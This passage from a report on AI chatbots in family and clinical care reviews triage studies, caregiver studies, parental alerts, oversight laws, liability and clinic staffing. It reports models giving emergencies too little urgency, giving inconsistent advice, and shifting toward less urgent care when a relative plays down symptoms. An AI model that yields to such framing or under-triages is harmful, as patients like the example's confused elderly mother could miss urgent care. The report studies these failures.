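These rules would let Mrs Doyle take the pill at three if she had only one a day, but her label lists two. If Anne sends a photograph of the label, the chatbot may tell her to skip the first pill because the second is due soon. Some medicines have their own rules. A person with Parkinson's disease who forgets one of four daily doses should take it when they remember and delay the later doses, even where the general rule would be to skip it.

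Mrs Doyle's confusion is a bigger problem than the pill, though. According to the NHS's *How to tell if someone is confused*, sudden confusion needs an ambulance or a trip to the emergency department, because the causes include infection, stroke and low blood sugar. Prescription medicines can also cause it, including furosemide, which can remove too much fluid or salt. If that has happened, another tablet could make Mrs Doyle worse. Anne didn't mention the confusion because her question was about a pill. A careful model would ask how her mother is today before answering, but Anne can't count on that.

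The change would be no less urgent if Mrs Doyle had dementia. Dementia UK's *Delirium and dementia* describes delirium, a sudden and intense confusion, as common in people with dementia and often caused by something treatable. The important question is whether Mrs Doyle is different from yesterday, and Anne can judge that better than any chatbot.

| Question | Can Anne check it? | If not, who can? |
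|---|---|---|
| Did her mother really miss the pill? | Usually, by looking in the box, unless her mother also takes tablets from the bottle | Pharmacist, if the count doesn't add up |
| How late is it, and when is the next one due? | Yes | |
| What is the rule for this medicine? | Often, from the leaflet | Pharmacist, especially for insulin, warfarin, or epilepsy and Parkinson's medicines |
| Is the confusion new? | Yes, by comparing her with yesterday and asking her name, her age and the date | |
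| What is causing the confusion? | No | Emergency clinicians if it is sudden, her own physician if it is gradual |
| Should the dose change? | No | Physician or another prescriber |

Anne should deal with her mother's confusion before she opens the chatbot. If it came on suddenly, she should call an ambulance, stay with her mother, gather the medicines and tell the crew about the missed pill. If her mother is her usual self, Anne can read the leaflet and ring a pharmacist with any questions it doesn't answer.

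### What happened when the public used models

Incomplete messages like Anne's are common. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine themselves in one or two of ten medical scenarios. For each scenario, participants chose one of five actions, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three models or to a control group who could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the NHS website.

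When the models received the full scenario and answered alone, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using models and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

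Part of the loss occurred before the models gave any advice. This table shows how often each model named at least one relevant condition.

| Model | Given the whole scenario | Talking with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the first message left out important information, and the person mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

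The rest of the loss came when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned about two conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants' final answers were only slightly more accurate, with 38.7% of the listed conditions correct.

For a caregiver, the result on choosing what to do matters more than the result on identifying conditions, because someone like Anne can call an ambulance without knowing the name of an infection. The models made no clear difference to what participants chose to do, which is disappointing but not alarming. The task may be harder at home than in the trial, where participants had every relevant fact in writing and no sick person to look after. But the data come from autumn 2024, and today's models are far stronger.

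A stronger model won't necessarily fix the problem, since people would still have to give it the right information. Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. A company that tests its chatbot only on simulated patients will therefore probably overestimate how well it works for the public.

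### Newer models and consumer products

The finding that ChatGPT Health underestimated 51.6% of emergencies rests on four cases, which covered two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 60 written cases, each run in 16 versions, but only those four were clear emergencies. They produced 64 answers, of which 33 advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33. ChatGPT Health made no such error in a separate set of 128 answers about textbook emergencies such as stroke and meningitis.

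OpenAI objected that people don't use the product this way. A spokesperson said the company designed it for a conversation with follow-up questions, while the test allowed only a single answer (Advisory Board, 2026). *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examined how much the format mattered. The researchers ran the original version of each of the 60 cases through six newer general models, but not through ChatGPT Health.

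For the four emergencies, the models' advice was not urgent enough in 17% of answers when they had to pick a letter from A to D, as in the original test, and in 50% when they answered a patient-style message in their own words. In all of these free-text failures, the models recommended same-day care. The four-point scale had no category for that, and the graders counted it as "within 24 to 48 hours". Many answers also told the patient to go to the emergency department if some further sign was present. That advice is useful if Anne checks for the sign, but dangerous if she reads only the first line. So 51.6% is a poor estimate of how often a real user would get bad advice, and there is no good estimate yet.

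Ramaswamy and colleagues found that, in borderline cases, adding a remark in which relatives or friends played down the symptoms raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Just over half of all the changes were towards less urgent care, although most of the new advice was still clinically acceptable. If Anne adds that her brother thinks their mother is only tired, the model may recommend less urgent care. She would do better to describe what she sees and leave out the family's theories.

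More recent models still miss some urgent cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tests models on questions about breathing problems, 50 of them high-risk. ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough for four of the 50, Gemini 3.5 Flash for eight and Grok 4.1 for eleven. However, the models received prewritten questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a tidy written case and a patient's own account. Repeating Bean and colleagues' trial with current models would show whether they have closed this gap.

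### Studies of caregivers' questions

In most research on caregivers and chatbots, experts rate the chatbot's answers. In Zhou, Zhu and colleagues' *Empowering Informal Caregivers of Persons With Early-Stage Dementia by Large Language Models* (2026), 12 people with experience of dementia care rated answers to 32 questions from ordinary GPT-4o and from a version whose prompts drew on dementia guidance. They found the second version more relevant, more satisfying and easier to act on, but saw no significant difference in accuracy or safety, though a study with 12 raters could easily have missed one. Still, the results suggest that advice can become more persuasive and practical without becoming more correct.

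The evidence on stroke is thinner. Karaca, Torlak and Tekin (2026), in *A comparative evaluation of ChatGPT and Gemini for stroke caregiver support*, put ten common questions to the two chatbots and had ten specialists score the answers. No caregivers took part. The scores were generally good and similar for both chatbots, but the specialists agreed poorly with one another, so the scores are little guide to the quality of any single answer. The specialists' criticisms are more informative. They noted that some advice relied on equipment the family might not own, and that some took too little account of the thinking problems that often follow a stroke.

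In July 2026, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues ran a more demanding test in *Large language models for late-life depression*. They wrote 90 questions, 30 of them from a caregiver's point of view, and psychiatrists judged the answers without knowing which model had written them. An acceptable answer had to be accurate and safe, identify the essential warning signs and recommend sufficiently urgent care.

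| | ChatGPT (GPT-5.5 Instant) | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Doubao (Seed2.0 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, all 90 questions | 78.9% | 72.2% | 60.0% |
| Acceptable answers, 30 caregiver questions | 76.7% | 70.0% | 53.3% |
| Acceptable answers, 30 high-risk questions | 63.3% | 50.0% | 36.7% |
| Advice not urgent enough, high-risk questions | 16.7% | 26.7% | 36.7% |

Mrs Doyle's situation on Saturday would fall in the high-risk group, and the psychiatrists counted it as a major error if a model failed to consider delirium when someone suddenly became confused. The models did worst on these high-risk questions, where a caregiver most needs them to be right. They also sometimes gave clinically different advice when asked the same question about a week later. This happened for 10% of repeated questions with ChatGPT and about 27% with Doubao. The researchers deliberately chose difficult questions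 and allowed no follow-up, so these error rates don't represent everyday use.

None of the three studies followed anyone at home. A highly rated answer helps Mrs Doyle only if Anne asks the right question, understands the reply and acts on it, and Bean and colleagues found that people often have trouble with those steps. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care* (Omidi, Bacsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the work on dementia and found mostly small pilots. In one, 21 caregivers used an app with a basic chatbot. After three months, depression scores were lower among the dozen or so caregivers whose data the researchers could analyse. This result concerns the caregivers' own health, and without a comparison group, the improvement may have had nothing to do with the app. Omidi and colleagues also cite a review of 40 studies of conversational AI in dementia care, which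 found no adequately sized trial comparing a language model with usual care.

### Teenagers, parents and alerts

Teenagers usually use chatbots themselves, and their parents may not know about the conversations. Laws against AI therapy don't stop teenagers from using general chatbots, so some companies have given parents a limited supervisory role. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can set quiet hours and switch off features such as voice and memory. The parent can't read the conversations, but if the software detects signs that the teenager may be thinking of self-harm, a human reviewer looks at the case and OpenAI may alert the parent.

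This puts the parent on the loop, but the parent can see very little. The controls also cover only the linked account, so a teenager can avoid them by signing out or using another company's chatbot.

No published trial seems to have tested whether such alerts prevent harm. The nearest evidence concerns a different safeguard, the banner in ChatGPT Health that directs users to a crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it on 14 written cases of adults with suicidal thoughts, and it appeared in only four. In one case, a man said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 versions of his message, but in none once the researchers added normal blood test results. Parental alerts may rely on better detection, but parents still shouldn't take the absence of an alert as a sign that all is well.

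False alarms are also a problem. Suppose 10 of 1,000 teenagers are in danger in a given month, and the system detects seven of them but also flags 1% of the others. Parents would receive about 17 alerts, ten of them mistaken, and the system would miss three teenagers in danger. These numbers are invented, but even a good detector will produce many false alarms because few teenagers are in acute danger at any one time. Human review can remove some of them, but it means that a stranger reads what a teenager wrote in private.

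A teenager who learns that the chatbot can alert a parent may stop confiding in it. The teenager might then talk to a person, turn to a chatbot with weaker safeguards, or tell no one. For some teenagers the parent is the problem, and an alert could make home less safe. Parents who use these controls should explain beforehand what can trigger an alert and agree on another adult the teenager could turn to, such as an aunt or a school nurse. If an alert comes, the parent should calmly ask about it, and call for help urgently if the answer is frightening. A teenager whose parent demands to see the phone is likely to switch to a different account.

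### What a care worker should do

A care worker who finds the same pill in Mrs Doyle's box must follow a care plan and her employer's medicines policy, so she has less freedom than Anne. She may have little official help with chatbots. Islington Council's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in adult social care*, a manual for staff in a London borough, notes that there is no statutory guidance on the subject, though professional standards still apply.

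Care workers from England, Wales and Scotland met in Oxford in May 2024 and wrote The Careworkers' Charity's *Careworkers' guidance and statement of expectations on the responsible use of AI* (2024). A wider group of more than 70 people and organisations, including people who receive care, worked on the Institute for Ethics in AI's *AI in Social Care White Paper* (2025), which starts from the values of care and discusses how the technology can support them. In SCIE's *Emerging AI Issues and Trends in Adult Social Care Insights Report* (2026), contributors from the sector saw real benefits in recording and access to information. Although they worried about consent, accuracy and accountability, they did not advise against AI overall.

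For questions about the pill itself, ordinary medicines guidance is more useful than any of this. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, expects social care staff to take medicines questions to the prescriber, a pharmacist or another health professional. *Managing medicines*, from the English care regulator CQC, warns that a late or missed dose of a time-sensitive medicine such as insulin may cause serious harm, and asks providers to record prescribers' replies. PrescQIPP's *Care homes* adds that care home staff should log missed doses as safety incidents and have a written time limit for contacting the GP or out-of-hours service.

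A chatbot can't take the place of any of those contacts. In practice, a care worker should stop typing and call someone when:

- the person is suddenly confused or seriously unwell (emergency services first, then the family and her manager)
- she would have to give, skip or delay a dose in a way the care plan doesn't cover
- the medicine is time-sensitive and the dose is already late
- the chatbot's answer conflicts with the label or the care plan

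She then writes down whom she called and what they advised. A model can still help her word a clear question for the pharmacist or explain a term in the care plan. She should leave out Mrs Doyle's name and other identifying details unless her employer has approved the tool, because a client's health records should not go into a chatbot on her own phone.

### When nobody answers the phone

All this advice assumes that a pharmacist or nurse is available, but often none is. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, in which questions about personal symptoms and emotional health rose in the evening and at night. Moëll and Sand Aronsson (2025), in *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models*, argue that prohibition would be impractical and would lead people to hide their use, so health services should help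 people use models more safely. Their argument seems right, but it doesn't show that a caregiver is better off with a model, which depends on what she would have done without it.

Suppose 100 caregivers each face an emergency, and a chatbot recognises 80% of emergencies. The table shows how many caregivers call for help, depending on how many would have called without the chatbot and how they use its answer.

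| Would call without a chatbot | Call if they do whatever it says | Call if it can only persuade them to call |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | 92 |
| 90 | 80 | 98 |

Caregivers who tend to wait do better if they follow the chatbot's advice, but those already likely to call do worse, because the advice leads some of them not to call. Both groups do best if they call when the chatbot advises it but never let it talk them out of calling. The figures are invented and based on the assumption that the chatbot is no more likely to miss an emergency when the caregiver would also have missed it. In reality, both probably miss the subtle emergencies, so the gain would be smaller. This rule also leads to more unnecessary calls, which is a real problem where ambulances are scarce or a visit is expensive.

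The argument for using a model is strongest where a mistake is easy to notice or correct. A caregiver can ask it to explain a discharge letter or help them prepare for the next appointment. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial offered to 5,960 US adults in Google's health app. People who used an assistant designed for visit preparation more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask than those who used a simpler chatbot. They answered a survey right after the chat, so the trial doesn't show whether their appointments went better.

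The choice is harder for a caregiver who can't reach anyone for days. If a water pill is late and Anne's mother is otherwise well, the leaflet will often be enough, and a model can help Anne understand it. If the leaflet is missing, the model's answer is probably better than a guess, provided Anne gives it the name of the medicine, the actual schedule and her mother's other conditions. If her mother is confused, someone still needs to examine her, even if that means a long drive.

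## What laws and professional rules require of the human reviewer

No law requires Anne to check a chatbot's answer before she acts on it. Rules on human review mostly concern clinics, insurers and software companies, and few require a clinician to read an output before it takes effect. More often they require a company to make software that people can check, or an employer to let staff disagree with the software.

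### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. Software that advises on diagnosis or treatment is usually high-risk, because EU medical device law already requires an outside body to assess it before sale. The tool that advised on Mrs Doyle's furosemide would count as high-risk. A scribe that only drafts notes usually would not, even though the tool got the wrong dose from the scribe's draft.

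Article 14 applies to the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Before sale, the company must design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its limits and notice when it isn't working properly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Article 26 requires the deployer, here the clinic, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The clinic must also follow the company's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the clinic has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must tell the company and the authorities and stop using it. National authorities can fine a company or clinic that breaches these duties up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual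 turnover.

Neither article requires a person to approve each output. Oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so one service might satisfy the Act by having a nurse review flagged calls, while another might need a physician to sign off every time. The Act covers three of Duke Health's four conditions for meaningful oversight: knowledge, authority and the ability to intervene. It doesn't mention the fourth, time, though a court might read that into "support".

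The Act as adopted applies these duties to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, hospitals that use such devices do not yet have to comply with these duties.

### The FDA's test for reviewable software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software and leaves the clinician's conduct to the states. Under a 2016 law, decision-support software escapes regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions:

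1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
2. It works from medical information, such as the patient's record or a guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA expects a company to meet the fourth condition by explaining in plain language what data the software uses, how it reaches a recommendation and how well it performed in testing. Software for emergencies is unlikely to meet the condition, because the clinician may not have time to review this information. The agency relaxed its guidance in January 2026, and software may now offer a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate.

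If software fails any of the four conditions, the company may need the FDA's authorisation before selling it. A clinician faces no consequences for not reviewing the advice, because the software only has to make review possible. Mrs Doyle's tool might pass by displaying the 80 mg a day it took from her chart and the guideline it applied. Her physician could then follow every step of the reasoning without seeing any sign that the 80 mg was wrong.

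The fourth condition also fits language models poorly. A model can cite its sources and write a clear explanation, but the explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Axios reports that in August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on assessing devices that use generative AI much as physicians are evaluated. That approach could put more weight on the model's performance and less on whether a person can retrace its reasoning.

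### The World Health Organization's advice

In 2024, the World Health Organization (WHO) published non-binding guidance for governments, developers and health services on large multimodal models, which handle images and other data as well as text. WHO warns that clinicians may overlook a model's errors through automation bias, and may lose skills by handing decisions over. It asks governments to have independent parties audit widely used models after release, and asks developers to involve patients and clinicians in design. WHO has also raised the idea of compensation funds that would pay injured patients without proof of fault, which would help when nobody can tell whether the model or the clinician caused the harm.

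### State laws that require a person

American states regulate the practice of medicine and much of health insurance, and their laws are more specific about who must review what. These four laws took effect in 2025.

| Law | Who reviews | What they review, and when | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, insurance denials | A physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue | Any decision to deny, delay or reduce care as medically unnecessary, before the insurer issues it | Regulators can fine the insurer, and a wilful breach is a crime |
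| Texas, AI in diagnosis and treatment | The practitioner who used the AI | Records created with AI, to the state medical board's standards | Civil penalties from $5,000 to $250,000 |
| California, messages to patients | A licensed or certified health professional | AI-written messages about the patient's clinical information, before the clinic sends them | The message must carry a disclaimer |
| Illinois, therapy | A licensed mental health professional | Treatment plans and therapeutic recommendations written by AI, before use | Fines of up to $10,000 per violation |

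California's insurance law lets insurers approve care automatically, which makes sense because a wrong approval costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial can harm the patient. But the law sets no minimum time for the physician's review. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed that account. Its software was a simple matching program, but a physician could approve an AI model's denials just as fast. Arizona's law, in force since mid-2026, tries to prevent such hasty reviews by requiring the insurer's medical director to exercise independent judgment on each denial and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

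According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), an AI-written message about clinical information must include a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a person, but the clinic can leave both out if a nurse reads and reviews the draft first. Anne would then have no sign that software wrote the advice to drink more water. Physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation missed about two-thirds of the errors in such drafts, so a quick review may be less useful to Anne than the disclaimer it replaces.

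Illinois law requires human review and also forbids AI to hold therapeutic conversations with clients. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Illinois with Colorado, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont.

### California's new laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more laws on decision support on 30 September 2026. Both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith.

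The first, AB 1979, requires hospitals, clinics and physicians' offices to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed clinician can still exercise independent judgment whenever decision-support software informs care. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), also forbids them to let AI independently perform any clinical function that legally requires a licence. Their AI also may not direct unlicensed staff in such a function, so a clinic's chatbot could not talk a care worker through a task reserved for nurses.

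The duty was stricter in an earlier version of the bill. In May the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) described it as requiring health facilities to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the software's output. The California Hospital Association objected that this made hospitals responsible for whether each clinician had exercised her judgment. The final law protects a clinician's ability to exercise her judgment, whether or not she does so. A physician who accepts every suggestion unread may be negligent, but her clinic could still have complied with this duty.

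The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) records that the board stayed neutral on the July version, which the California Nurses Association sponsored. The board can discipline a physician who breaks the new law, and licensing boards can ask a court to stop AI from doing work that requires a licence. The law sets no fine of its own for hospitals.

It also exempts documentation and communication that involve no professional judgment. An automated appointment reminder is clearly exempt. It is less clear whether an ambient scribe is, because choosing what to leave out of a note takes judgment. The hospital association had complained that the earlier bill would cover discharge summaries drafted by scribes.

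The second law, SB 503, is about bias, such as software that leads to worse care for people of one ethnic group. Developers and health services must make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce such risks. According to Reed Smith, developers must tell their customers, among other things, what data they trained the system on, how they evaluated its performance and limits, and how they recommend monitoring it. The firm expects health services to welcome this, since developers are generally unwilling to share it. A reviewer who knows where a tool performs poorly can better choose which outputs to question, provided her employer passes this information on.

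### The bills that Newsom vetoed

On the same day, Newsom vetoed two bills that would have changed the reviewer's position more directly. AB 2575 would have barred employers from retaliating against a worker solely for overriding the software or relying on it, though the worker would still have had to meet the normal standard of care. National Nurses United, the nurses' union, had promoted the bill alongside AB 1979.

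AB 2575 would also have removed a legal defence. If Mrs Doyle came to harm on 160 mg of furosemide, the company that made the tool might argue that her physician's failure to reject the dose was a "superseding cause", a later event that ends the company's liability. The bill would have barred that argument for anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the tool.

According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), by the physician Azra Bihorac, Newsom objected that the state's Labor Commissioner would have to rule on clinical standards, which are outside that office's expertise. He gave no reason for rejecting the change to liability. Bihorac concludes that California has strengthened the requirement that judgment stay with the clinician but has not added the proposed protections for clinicians who disagree with software their employer bought. That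 seems right, although existing employment law may still protect some of them.

The other vetoed bill, SB 903, concerned psychotherapy. Its author, Senator Padilla, said in a statement from his office that AI could be a professional's tool but "cannot be the professional itself". According to GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026), the bill would have required a licensed professional to review and approve AI's therapeutic decisions, diagnoses, treatment plans, readings of a person's emotions, and judgments about how urgently someone needed therapy. AI could have given a standard questionnaire, scored it and sent the score to a professional, but could not have interpreted the score without approval. The bill made an exception for software the FDA had cleared to hold therapeutic conversations.

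SB 903 would also have barred the licensing boards from disciplining a therapist if her employer required her to use a tool and a feature she couldn't change broke the rules. The employer would have been responsible for deploying the tool lawfully. According to its *Bill Analysis* (2026), the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' position on the July version was "support if amended".

Newsom thought the bill was too broad and objected especially to requiring direct approval of routine screening decisions. His concern about workload is reasonable. If 1,000 people a week completed a screening interview and each approval took three minutes, a service would need 50 hours of professional time a week, more than one full-time therapist works. But a person whom the software wrongly classed as low-risk might never reach a therapist who could notice the mistake. A narrower bill could have let the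 software move people up the queue on its own and required approval only before it turned someone away, as the insurance laws do for denials.

### What the professional bodies want

A framework published in August 2026 by the American Medical Association (AMA) and the Digital Medicine Society accepts that technology will change individual tasks but describes the physician's core responsibilities as fairly stable. According to Axios, these include human connection, clinical judgment and stewardship of the technology. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Axios that performing a diagnostic test is not in itself the practice of medicine, which he called an art. Such broad responsibilities are hard to turn into a rule about which drafts a physician must read, and the framework carries no penalty for physicians who ignore it.

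A later AMA brief, as reported in Vaidya (2026), *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, gives physicians, developers and health organisations distinct duties to keep AI from harming patients. The AMA argues that physicians shouldn't have to stand between the software and the patient when they don't control much of its development and deployment. This is the AMA's argument rather than a change in the law, as the headline may suggest, and its members would benefit from sharing the liability. The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members discipline physicians, advised in 2024 that a physician who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations.

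### Who takes the blame when review fails

In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) object that clinician review moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. They argue that such review assumes a clinician can look after patients while reliably catching the errors of complex software. They give the example of an endocrinologist who thinks a thyroid nodule is a benign cyst when an AI tool flags it as suspicious.

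A clinician usually takes on more legal risk by overriding an AI tool's flag than by accepting it. Suppose the tool flags 100 nodules that she considers harmless, and two turn out to be cancer. If she overrides every flag, she spares 98 patients an unnecessary biopsy, but the two with cancer can point to a record showing that the software flagged their nodules. If she accepts every flag, 98 patients have a biopsy they didn't need, but few are likely to sue because the procedure looked cautious. She therefore has a reason to defer to the tool even when her own judgment is nearly always right.

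Experiments with members of the public suggest that this worry is realistic. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four versions of a story in which AI advised a physician on a drug dose and the patient was harmed. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the physician more favourably if she had followed the advice. When it had recommended unusual care, they did not judge her similarly favourably for rejecting the advice and giving standard care.

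*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) examined the endocrinologist's situation more closely. More than 1,300 US adults read about a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain bleed case, about 56% sided with the patient when there was no AI, about 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 73% when the AI had found it. The 73% fell to about 49% when participants also learned how often the AI's positive findings were wrong. The same information made less difference in the lung cancer case.

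Participants in both studies read short summaries, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another. Neither study involved a language model that gives reasons for its advice. Still, the second result suggests that a hospital can help protect its clinicians by measuring how often its tool raises false alarms, so that it can show a court why a reasonable physician might override the tool.

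The best reply to Toro-Tobon and colleagues comes from their own example, in which the endocrinologist has examined the patient. If she is right about the cyst, removing her from the decision would mean a needless biopsy. Their argument is a reason not to treat her as the final safeguard for the whole system, but it doesn't show that she should have no say. The four conditions that Duke Health describes offer a way to keep her judgment without expecting the impossible of her, because her employer would have to meet them. The objection still holds where the employer doesn't meet those conditions.

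Legislators can settle who pays when something goes wrong, which good working conditions don't do. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A patient harmed by a defective product can claim from its manufacturer without proving negligence. The manufacturer's liability to the patient isn't reduced when someone else's mistake contributed to the harm. California's AB 2575 would have had a similar effect. The patient still has to prove that the software was defective, though courts can presume this in some technically difficult cases. A single wrong answer from a model that usually performs well may not be enough to prove a defect.

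### What the rules ask of families

These rules give relatives some information and a few rights but don't require them to review anything. Under the EU's AI Act, Anne isn't a deployer when she uses a chatbot to help her mother, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use. In California, a disclaimer on an AI-written message would include instructions for reaching a person, and only a human could deny her mother's care as medically unnecessary.

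The FDA's exemption for reviewable software covers only tools for health professionals. A company that sold an app to advise family caregivers on doses could not rely on the exemption and might need FDA authorisation. The maker of a general chatbot can say the product isn't intended for medical use, so a chatbot, the tool Anne is most likely to use, may face less regulation than an app designed for her.

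AB 1979 also extends California's medical confidentiality law to health care chatbots. The extension protects what a caregiver types only if the company markets the chatbot as supporting health services, so the same question about furosemide could be confidential medical information in one app but not another.

SB 903 would have required the patient or a legally authorised representative to consent before AI could record a therapy session, and accepting general terms would not have counted as consent. Either could have refused without affecting the patient's right to care. A relative without that legal authority, such as a daughter who drives her mother to therapy, could not have given or refused consent on the patient's behalf.

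## Assigning, staffing and monitoring oversight in a health service

The EU's AI Act requires a clinic to assign oversight to competent people, but it doesn't specify which nurse should read the chatbot's conversations on a given day. If the clinic doesn't decide either, everyone can assume that someone else is doing it. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, calls this an "accountability vacuum", in which laws may well apply, but either nobody has clearly allocated the work of buying, testing, monitoring and correcting the system, or the arrangement fails in practice.

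### Four jobs in one clinic

Suppose Mrs Doyle's clinic uses an ambient scribe, a decision-support tool and a chatbot that asks heart failure patients about their weight and breathing every morning. The table shows one way to divide the oversight work. The safety lead is a nurse with half a day a week set aside for the job. In a real clinic, each entry would be a person's name, with a deputy to cover holidays.

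| Job | Scribe | Decision tool | Patient chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks outputs | Physician who saw the patient, before sign-off | Physician, before ordering; pharmacist, for dose changes | Duty nurse: flagged conversations at once, a random sample weekly |
| Receives concerns from staff and families | Duty nurse if a patient may be at risk today, otherwise safety lead | Same | Same |
| Tracks errors | Safety lead, who compares 20 signed notes a month with recordings | Safety lead, using the pharmacist's log of corrected doses | Safety lead, using the duty nurse's log |
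| Can switch it off | Any physician for her own visits; medical director for everyone | Pharmacist for one drug; medical director for the whole tool | Duty nurse, at once |

Physicians check the notes but don't track the errors in them, because a physician can't report an error she missed. One person tracks all three systems because an error in one can cause an error in another. The decision tool recommended 160 mg of furosemide for Mrs Doyle because of an error by the scribe. A pharmacist who tracked only the decision tool might ask its vendor to fix the wrong product.

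Families need a single contact for much the same reason. Anne may know that the take-home sheet is wrong without knowing which software wrote it, or even that software wrote it. AHRQ advises health services to define what counts as an AI safety event and to give frontline staff a way to flag worrying outputs. This clinic might count any wrong medicine, dose, allergy, diagnosis or level of urgency that gets past sign-off or reaches a patient, whether or not it causes harm. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026) describes health systems that have introduced AI flags and central reporting. A small clinic might need only a tick box on its existing incident form.

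The duty nurse can stop the chatbot without asking anyone, but only the medical director can restart it. A needless pause means staff have to make some phone calls, whereas waiting for permission could leave a dangerous fault running all weekend. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, points out that overseers need the technical means as well as the authority to deactivate a system. The clinic must also decide who calls the patients while the chatbot is off.

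### The staffing sum

A service that produces 1,000 outputs a day and spends two minutes reviewing each one needs about 33 hours of review a day, which is more than four eight-hour shifts without breaks. If the service runs five days a week and each clinician works 44 weeks a year, it needs about five full-time posts.

Some of this reviewing replaces other work, since a physician who no longer writes her own notes can use part of the time she saves to check drafts. But reviewing the decision tool's suggestions and the chatbot's morning conversations is new work, because nobody wrote those suggestions or held those conversations before.

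Many proposals therefore match the depth of review to the risk. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, suggests that a service might only audit administrative tasks afterwards, while diagnosis and treatment need stronger checks beforehand. Devanand, Verghese and colleagues (2026), in *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care*, sort tasks into three tiers by how much harm an error could do, whether staff could reverse it, and how much clinical judgment the output needs:

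- Tier 1 includes drafting discharge summaries and teaching materials. A clinician reviews the output before using it.
- Tier 2 includes interpreting guidelines and summarising complex patients for ward rounds. The clinician must check the output deliberately, as she would a junior colleague's advice.
- Tier 3 includes drug doses, ventilator settings and end-of-life decisions. Models have no place here outside research or tightly controlled pilots.

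A clinic that strictly followed the third rule would not use a tool that recommends furosemide doses in routine care. Devanand and colleagues wrote for intensive care, where there is less time to correct a mistake. They present the tiers as expert proposals that still need testing.

This invented plan shows how matching review to risk changes the sum for 1,000 outputs.

| Outputs | Number a day | Review | Time |
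|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment advice and replies about new symptoms | 100 | All, five minutes each | 8 h 20 min |
| Visit notes and discharge instructions | 300 | All, two minutes each | 10 h |
| Appointment replies and general information | 600 | Random 5%, two minutes each | 1 h |
| Total | 1,000 | | 19 h 20 min |

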